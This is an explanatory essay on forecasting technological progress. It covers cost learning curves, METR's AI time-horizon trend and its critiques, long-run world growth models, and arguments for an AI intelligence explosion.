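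Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared six equations. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth was Goddard's law, in which cost depends on how much the industry makes in the current year, because large factories make each unit more cheaply. In the last two, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined Wright's law with Goddard's, and the economist William Nordhaus combined Wright's law with Moore's.

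Nagy and colleagues tested the equations with rolling hindcasts, as Philippon later did for productivity. They left Nordhaus's equation out of the final ranking because it fitted the past well but made large and erratic errors on new data, a sign of overfitting.

Of the remaining five, Wright's law made the best forecasts and Moore's law was a close second. The evidence that errors grew faster under Moore's law as forecasts looked further ahead was only borderline at the 5% significance level. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, and the combination of Wright and Goddard did worse over long ones, probably because its extra parameter made it prone to overfitting. But all five had similar errors. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so knowing how erratic a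 technology has been helps a forecaster more than choosing the right law.

The two laws performed similarly because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record. The measured values of w clustered around m/g, as Sahal's formula predicts. Telling the two laws apart would require many technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and the database had too few.

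The study is evidence against the idea that only computing improves exponentially. Gas pipelines and beer also followed Moore's law, but improved much more slowly. However, Nagy and colleagues used whatever technologies had at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data. Products that failed early rarely leave such records, so the sample probably makes technological progress look steadier than it is.

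### How the errors grow

Nagy and colleagues extended a fitted trend line, so when the latest price was above the line, the forecast began with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest price instead. They treated the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift:

ln p(t) = ln p(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of a technology's price changes by an average amount μ, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock n(t) with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after one raises the price, the price resumes its usual rate of decline from the higher level and does not return to the old trend line.

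To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the last m years (here m is a number of years, not the rate in Moore's law), multiplied it by τ and added it to the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year, so a short record adds the most error to distant forecasts. With five years of past changes, the bracket is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. With twenty years of past changes, the bracket for the twenty-year forecast falls to 40.

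Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving, and are little help in identifying such technologies.

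For the remaining 53, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The squared errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the predicted errors matched the actual ones when they assumed that 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change. The individual records suggested a figure closer to 25%, so the model may be wrong about why the errors were larger, even though it describes their size well. Forecasts also improved with more years of history, up to at least 16, which would not happen if the rates of improvement often changed. The pattern was similar with up to 35 years, but only five records were long enough to test this.

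Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The steady trend was therefore strong evidence that prices would fall, though it gave little indication of how far.

Tests like these are uncommon. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies that extrapolate technological trends. They read 327 papers in full and kept only the 25 that had a clear method, stated data sources and a test on data held back from the fitting. They also note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

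### From product costs to AI capability

These studies tested quantities like the price of computing power, so their results apply fairly directly to that price. They apply less well to measures of AI capabilities, which have no natural unit and no close equivalent of cumulative production. We also don't have fifty similar series from which to learn how often such trends break.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. A capability that doubles every seven months has a rate of 1.19, faster than any of their technologies, including DNA sequencing at 0.84. If the same rule held, K would be about 0.92, and the error formula would give a five-year forecast from a six-year record a standard error of a factor of 16 in either direction, even with independent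 shocks. A factor of 16 is four doublings, or 28 months at that pace, so the capability could easily arrive more than two years early or late. Applying a rule for product costs to AI is speculative, but it shows how wide a reasonable margin of error might be, even without allowing for a change in the trend itself.

### Feedback or more inputs

One common explanation for a long exponential trend is that technology feeds on itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people had always expected the future to be much like the present. *What's Your Law?* (2004) explains the mechanism as positive feedback, in which the methods produced at one stage of progress help to create the next. His example is computer design, which goes much faster with the help of computers. Kurzweil also describes Moore's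 law as the fifth in a series of technologies that kept computing power growing exponentially, so one technology could reach its limits without ending the overall trend.

The second explanation is that growth stays constant because people keep putting more effort into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6% to 7% a year over about 45 years. Effort rose and productivity fell in every other industry and product they examined. For research as a whole, *Infinite Growth* (2022) reports their estimate that productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep growth constant.

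A simple model makes the difference between the explanations clearer. Let A be the density of chips and S the number of researchers, and suppose that

(1/A) × dA/dt = cSA^(−β)

The left side is the percentage growth rate, c is a constant, and β describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can produce exponential growth indefinitely, as Kurzweil's explanation requires. Bloom and colleagues' figure implies that β is above 0. Density that doubles every two years doubles 22.5 times in 45 years, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 4.2 by 22.5 gives a β of about 0.19, which means that each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before.

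If the number of researchers stops growing and β is 0, density still doubles every two years and rises 32-fold in a decade. If β is instead 0.19, the model becomes the growth law with an exponent p of about 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential. Density then rises about 15-fold in the first decade and 87-fold over two decades, compared with 1,024-fold over two decades on the old trend.

If AI systems do all the research instead, and their number or speed rises in proportion to chip density, S grows with A and p becomes about 1.8. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the model reaches a singularity in about three and a half years. This result is close to the four years in Solomonoff's model and unrealistic for the same reasons. The model also assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work, however many there are. But it shows why evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does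 not rule out an acceleration. If the supply of human researchers has been holding growth to a constant rate, replacing them with AI removes that limit. If feedback has been driving the trend, AI researchers might be just the next stage of that feedback, and the growth rate need not change.

The history of chips suggests that feedback is not a complete explanation. Computers helped engineers design chips throughout this period, yet the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers. It might have needed even more without that help, so feedback may still have contributed. On this evidence, Moore's law was exponential in time largely because research effort also grew exponentially, much as Wright's law looks like Moore's law when production grows exponentially.

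### METR's time horizon

The best-known exponential trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is based on how long tasks take a skilled person, not how long the AI works. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

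Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes about an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster. They included 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less because early models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could do almost nothing longer.

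METR timed the tasks by recording more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years' experience. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no suitable attempts. It fixed the length of seven difficult research problems at eight hours, and to succeed at one, an AI model had to match the average score that people reached in about that time.

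Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code. Kwa and colleagues fitted the results with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues later used for benchmark scores:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. β, which is unrelated to the β in the chip model, sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than h. If the factor is five, a model with a horizon of 110 minutes succeeds at 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

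GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of 12 leading models' horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The line explained about 98% of the variation, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes an S-curve rather than an exponential. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted much worse. The measurement method did not create the exponential shape, because each horizon is calculated without using the model's release date.

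Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2029. Their 80% interval was about two years wide and accounted only for noise in the data. They thought most of the uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and ordinary work.

The forecast depends much more on the slope of the line than on its level. The trend reached a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

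### Objections to the time horizon

Many objections concern the length of the measured time horizons. People who know a project well can work much faster than METR's contractors did. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast dates would move by only about two years, and the doubling time would stay the same.

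Timing errors that vary with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The time estimates for SWE-bench came from annotators who imagined an engineer already familiar with the software. For four of the easiest problems, these estimates implied about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors took 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the easy tasks made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

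METR's timings are least certain for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. Counting only successes tends to make these tasks look shorter than they are, and Kwa and colleagues thought this might make them underestimate the pace of progress. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29% of these rely on an expert's estimate of the time needed because METR had no valid human measurement.

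Another objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. A computer program scores every task, none involves other people or competing agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point, after allowing for task length. But they had risen at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy problems. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR also reports that its later work found substantially lower performance when people judged the results as a whole than when the scoring was automatic.

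Critics also point out that an assistant that fails half the time is of limited use. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon, so requiring greater reliability shortens the horizon but hardly changes how fast it grows. METR can't check whether this also holds at 99%, because that would require far more tasks and almost perfect scoring. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on each task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

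The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long, but struggles with simple spatial reasoning. It still considers the trend clear enough to suggest that METR is measuring something real. METR also found exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. However, Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was a poor guide to success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as useful summaries of performance on one set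 of tasks, not as constants that describe a model.

In METR's task suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they re-estimated the horizons with a curve that allows for this, some moved outside METR's published error ranges. They did not dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted each model's underlying ability, rescaled, without using human time, the points almost coincided with METR's original ones. They also warned that human time and difficulty may be related differently for tasks longer than those in the suite.

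In response to proposals to fit an S-curve instead, METR says that growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. Growth could also become faster than exponential. By METR's definition, an AI system that could do everything human experts can do, however long it took the experts, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

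The exponential growth in time horizons, like that in chips, relied on growing inputs. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025. They expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, but thought that training models to act as agents could speed it up or might already have given it a one-time boost. They also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, just below the range where Kwa and colleagues expected the trend to steepen.

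## Accelerating growth in the long historical record

The exponential trends in chips, solar panels and AI cover a few decades. Over thousands of years, the rate of economic growth has risen enormously. Some economists and forecasters conclude that a constant growth rate is the wrong default, because it treats the last century or two as normal.

The table uses estimates of world population that DeLong (1998) took from earlier researchers, plus a World Bank figure for 2023. The doubling times are calculated from these figures.

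| Period | Population at start and end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 million to 50 million | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million to 170 million | 570 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million to 425 million | 730 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 330 years |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 140 years |
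| 1850 to 1950 | 1.2 billion to 2.5 billion | 94 years |
| 1950 to 1998 | 2.5 billion to 6 billion | 38 years |
| 1998 to 2023 | 6 billion to 8.06 billion | 59 years |

Population growth was irregular, and slower in the first thousand years AD than in the thousand years before. But if population had kept doubling every 2,500 years, there would now be fewer than 120 million people. A forecast that assumed a constant growth rate would have been far too low if made at almost any date before 1950, and too high if made since the late twentieth century.

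### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. They started from the usual equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. For most species, biologists expect a to fall as N rises, because animals compete for food and space, and the result is an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might make everyone safer and better fed. They therefore let a rise with N, which leads to

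N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87. Because k is so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, when it becomes infinite.

This is the growth law with p of about 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. From 1960, the next three doublings would end in about 1993, 2010 and 2018, and infinitely many more would follow before the end of 2026.

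The fraction 0.87 puts t₀ in the middle of November. The 13th is a Friday and also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes the choice of day as a joke. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." They also ran the equation backwards for fun and calculated that the first human lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

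They were more serious about the trend, and wanted governments to hold the population steady, which meant cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. They also defended the forecast by arguing that it reached only 4% beyond their last data point. That percentage is measured in calendar years since the time of Christ, and the forecast reached infinitely many population doublings beyond the data.

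The date has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The equation did well for longer than one might expect. Willms (2010) notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday. By 1998 the equation's prediction of 6.4 billion was above the actual population of about 6 billion, and its prediction for 2023 was 47 billion.

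The population's growth rate fell below the hyperbolic curve before its size did. Under the equation, growth would be 0.99/(t₀ − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and nearly 13% in 2019. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2019. This helps to explain why Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, dates the end of hyperbolic growth to the 1970s, while the population figures in Yakovenko's charts fall below the line only after 2000.

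### People, ideas and food

The doomsday equation does not explain how a larger population leads to faster population growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a three-step mechanism.

More people have more ideas. Economists call ideas non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A better plough needs only one inventor, however many farmers copy it. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, the level of technology A grows at a rate proportional to the population P:

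(1/A) × dA/dt = gP

Ideas then raise output. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. A simple equation for output is Y = AP^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is between 0 and 1.

Finally, output supports more people. Kremer followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that when income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. Income per person, AP^(α−1), therefore stays constant over the long run, and P must rise in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 1/2, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people. Combining the steps gives

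(1/P) × dP/dt = gP / (1 − α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so p is 2 again. This time the exponent follows from assumptions about people and land, and it can be tested against the data.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the shape of one curve. But few societies have been so isolated, and a large early population may itself have resulted from good land or a head start in technology.

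The last step of the mechanism no longer holds. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates later, until families have far fewer children than they could feed. Worldwide, women had about 5 children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation is that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. David Roodman writes in an article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that for most of history better farming produced more people at about the same standard of living, while in the last century it has mostly raised the standard of living.

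Even without this change, the curve could not have continued for long. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that a population can't double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. By 2019, the doomsday equation implied a doubling time of under six years. Societies can partly compensate for this limit by moving more people into research, as the chip industry did, but only until everyone suitable is a researcher.

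### One accelerating curve with random shocks

Kremer's equation describes a smooth path, while real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the model. He wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be ordinary fluctuations around a single accelerating curve. His equation describes gross world product, Y, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

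dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term represents output that people reinvest in producing more, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. When δ is negative, the second term represents steady decay, such as lost knowledge and worn-out equipment. The last term adds a random shock dW at every moment, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Without shocks or decay, the equation reduces to the growth law with p = 1 + B.

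Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, a period in which he estimates that world output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion. It gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so p is about 1.55 and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, half of the possible futures reach infinite output by 2047, and the chance of never reaching it is about 10^−69. That probability assumes the equation is exactly right, so it mainly shows that the equation almost rules out any other outcome.

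Errors in the oldest figures don't change the projected date of the explosion much. When Roodman raised or lowered every estimate by an amount that reflected its uncertainty, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The choice of what to measure matters more. The model gives 2175 when fitted to population alone. When fitted to income per person, it puts the explosion before 6600 BC, so it clearly doesn't describe living standards.

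Two results count against a single curve. First, Roodman compared each observation with the model's prediction from earlier data and found that output was persistently higher than predicted in the first century of industrialisation and persistently lower after 1960. Independent shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in one direction. Second, the predicted date moved later with more data. With data up to 2000, the median year was 2031 using Roodman's output series and 2022 using DeLong's. Another 19 years of data moved the median for Roodman's series to 2047.

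Roodman nevertheless argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard economic models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. When he let every input depend on output, the modeled economy almost always shrank or kept accelerating.

In Roodman's illustrative model, growth can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, unless each doubling of technology cuts the progress that a given investment produces by a factor of more than 512. He estimates a factor of about 8 from the US data that Bloom and colleagues used. The model allows for falling fertility but assumes that better education fully makes up for the smaller population. If education doesn't fully compensate, the demographic transition weakens the feedback.

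Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. When he added a natural resource that production uses up to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse to zero output. He therefore treats the fit as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its last two centuries suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a large rise.

### A sequence of exponential eras

Growth can also accelerate over the long run while remaining exponential most of the time. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world output as a combination of exponentials with very different doubling times. A fast-growing way of life starts out too small to notice, overtakes the old one and then sets the pace for the whole economy. These are the estimates from Hanson's preferred version, in a draft revised in 2000:

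| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times |

If another era sped up growth by one of these factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

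The timing is much less certain. One way of comparing the eras gave dates of 2067, 2075 and 2120 for the next transition. Another gave 1976, 1996 and 2072, the first two of which had already passed when Hanson wrote. In a later version of the paper, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

Hanson's eras fit the data better than a simple hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, but they have more adjustable parameters. When fitted to data up to 1900, the preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000 and a plain sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold in his data.

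The industrial era is the weakest part of the model. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, rather than every 6.3 years as in the model. He explained the gap by saying the world was still in a slow transition, which implies that growth should have kept speeding up. By Roodman's figures, it slowed instead, and output took about 19 years to double after 2000.

Roodman also points out that the model requires the growth processes behind farming and industry to have existed, in tiny amounts, among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Dividing growth into eras doesn't necessarily avoid a singularity. If new eras keep coming and each grows a hundred times faster than the last, the transitions get closer together and output still reaches infinity in a finite time.

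AI Impacts looked for abrupt transitions without assuming a particular growth curve. It checked whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC. These cases give some support for sudden jumps, but they rely on early figures that may be badly wrong.

### A single break, and the quality of the early data

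Ben Garfinkel, a researcher, thinks the evidence fits a single large change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits hyperbolic growth. Before then, growth may have been roughly exponential, or too irregular for any simple equation. Farming societies relied on muscle, wood and wind, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. If growth sped up mainly because these conditions changed, the speed-up was a single event, and the record gives little reason to expect another.

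Garfinkel's main criticism is that most population figures before modern censuses are guesses. The sources also draw on one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose output estimates most of these studies use, relied heavily on one 1978 atlas of population for every date before 1500, so agreement between data sets is only weak evidence that they are right. HYDE, a widely used environmental database, gives margins of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. For income in 10,000 BC, Roodman assumed a subsistence level of $400 per person a year.

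A single error somewhat larger than HYDE's margin would remove most of the evidence that population growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. In the table of population estimates, population grew about 4.2-fold between the years 1 and 1750. At the same rate, it would have grown about 3,800-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 1, but the estimates show only 42-fold growth. Taken at face value, they rule out a constant rate before 1750. If the true population in the year 1 were 340 million, twice the estimate, growth from then to 1750 would be only 2.1-fold. That rate implies about 73-fold growth between 10,000 BC and the year 1, close to the 85-fold growth calculated from the revised population.

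When Garfinkel fitted the data up to 1700, he got a range for p of about 0.8 to 1.5. This range includes both exponential growth and acceleration almost as strong as Roodman found for the whole record. Garfinkel puts little weight even on this result because the data are so poor.

Yakovenko also finds a break, using HYDE's figures for the years before 1800. In his fit, population grew almost exponentially between 10,000 and 3000 BC, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then accelerated gently, following

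dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

with T equal to 2,800 years. The second term is small at first and overtakes the first in about 1191. Around 1700, C fell to a quarter of its earlier value, so population began to grow about four times as fast. Only then did it follow a nearly pure hyperbola, heading for infinity in 2030. Before 1700 the curve pointed to the year 3130.

That contradicts the doomsday paper, in which von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Elizabeth I could have used the population figures of her time to predict the date to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's reading, she would have been wrong by more than a thousand years, because the process that produced the later hyperbola had not yet begun.

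Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels. This explanation fits the timing poorly, because coal added little to world output before the nineteenth century. Garfinkel suggests that new crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, caused much of the earlier surge. The break may also be partly an artifact of the data. Roodman avoided HYDE's population figures because they include many interpolated values, which can be mistaken for evidence of a smooth curve.

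Yakovenko's forecast is less convincing than his account of the past. To avoid predicting an infinite population, he replaced the hyperbola with a symmetrical curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. But the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by nearly 1% a year, fast enough to pass 8.23 billion by about 2026. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

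In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman argues that choosing between such accounts requires a model of the random errors. Without one, any curve can be fitted to any record, even the Manhattan skyline to population history, because the leftover errors can take whatever values are needed. Proponents of each account must therefore state how the errors behave and then check whether the actual errors match. Kremer did this and Roodman extended his approach, but most descriptions of separate eras or a single break don't include such a model.

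Roodman also objects that much of Garfinkel's case is against a p of exactly 2, when any value above 1 leads to a singularity. He accepts that growth may well speed up in episodes, because his own model handles industrialisation badly. An explicit model can't fix bad data, but it lets researchers see where the model fails, as Roodman did with industrialisation.

### The chance of another acceleration

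The record gives good reason to doubt that today's growth rate is permanent, but much less guidance on how likely a change is. Suppose farming and industry were the only two great accelerations since 10,000 BC. Two accelerations in 12,000 years imply a chance of less than 2% per century. The estimate is much higher if accelerations are counted per doubling of world output instead of per century. Output doubled between 15 and 16 times over that period, or about eight times for each acceleration. At one doubling every 19 years, output would double about five times in the next century, and the chance of another acceleration would be roughly 50%.

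Counting in doublings makes sense if new ways of producing things depend on the size of the economy, as in Kremer's mechanism. Two events are too few to show whether doublings are the right unit. Growth hasn't accelerated since 1960, which is also evidence against the higher figure, especially because the demographic transition explains why the old feedback weakened.

AI could restore that feedback. People now spend extra income on living better, and tractors and factories can replace workers but can't do research. If AI systems could do research, a richer society could build more of them. In Kremer's equations, P would then be the total number of human and AI researchers, and it would again grow with output. As in the chip model, growth could become hyperbolic if AI could fully replace human researchers.

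None of the historical fits contains evidence that this will happen. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from past output alone, with no data on computers or AI. We would need models of AI research itself to estimate whether AI can do all of research, and whether its discoveries would come fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The historical record is also a poor guide to the speed of such a process, because every earlier round of the feedback depended on people, who take about 20 years to grow up, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it.

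## The case for a hard takeoff

The case for a hard takeoff is mostly about what would change if minds better than ours did the research. Its premises are about brains, computers and the difficulty of improving an intelligent system, and growth curves serve mainly as illustrations.

I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought that once a machine surpassed people at all intellectual work, including designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would never need to invent anything else.

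The conclusion also requires that more intelligent designers keep making roughly proportionate improvements. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, but each later improvement is only half as large as the one before. Together, these improvements raise intelligence by about 21%, and then progress stalls. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the required premise the proportionality thesis, and much of the later debate concerns whether it is true.

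### Three ideas about the singularity

People often use "singularity" for several ideas, which Yudkowsky (2007) sorted into three schools. The accelerating-change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong form is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. The event-horizon school, which comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than any new gadget could. Its strong form is that people can't predict such a future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being equally smart.

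The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Yudkowsky, argues that because intelligence produces technology, technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this argument, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, and AI far surpasses humans before physical limits stop it.

The milder claims support one another, but the stronger ones conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after smarter-than-human AI, which the event-horizon school denies. It also assumes that such AI would improve chips no faster than human researchers do.

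In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls a chart of Kurzweil's on which a $1,000 computer first matched one human brain, then a thousand and then a billion, all at the usual pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked him why the pace would stay the same once computers had far surpassed the human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going, and suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable. Yudkowsky cautions that this answer was impromptu, but the extrapolation does require the difficulty of the work and the ability of the researchers to rise together and cancel out.

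Yudkowsky considers the extreme case of minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and could fit the time between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death into 21 hours. It would be surprising if they still needed 18 months to produce each new generation of chips. The example is persuasive if researchers spend most of their time thinking, but less so if they spend most of it waiting for factories and experiments.

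### Constant brains and the comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky begins by observing that much the same kind of brain has produced all technological progress so far. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to support larger populations and build better tools, but they couldn't make their brains larger or faster. An AI could use its gains to improve itself.

There is good evidence that human brains have stayed roughly constant. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began, but much of that change probably concerned things like diet and skin colour. The assumption that past research effort was constant is weaker, because education and computers made the same brains more productive, and the chip industry kept adding researchers to maintain its pace. AI researchers would have to make up for the end of that growth before they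 could accelerate the trend.

The second premise is that small differences between brains can have enormous effects. In his 2008 blog post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky points out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about four times as large but have broadly the same anatomy. If natural selection could produce this difference by trial and error, engineers might also find large improvements easily. Yudkowsky says that this history only "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which intelligence becomes much more powerful.

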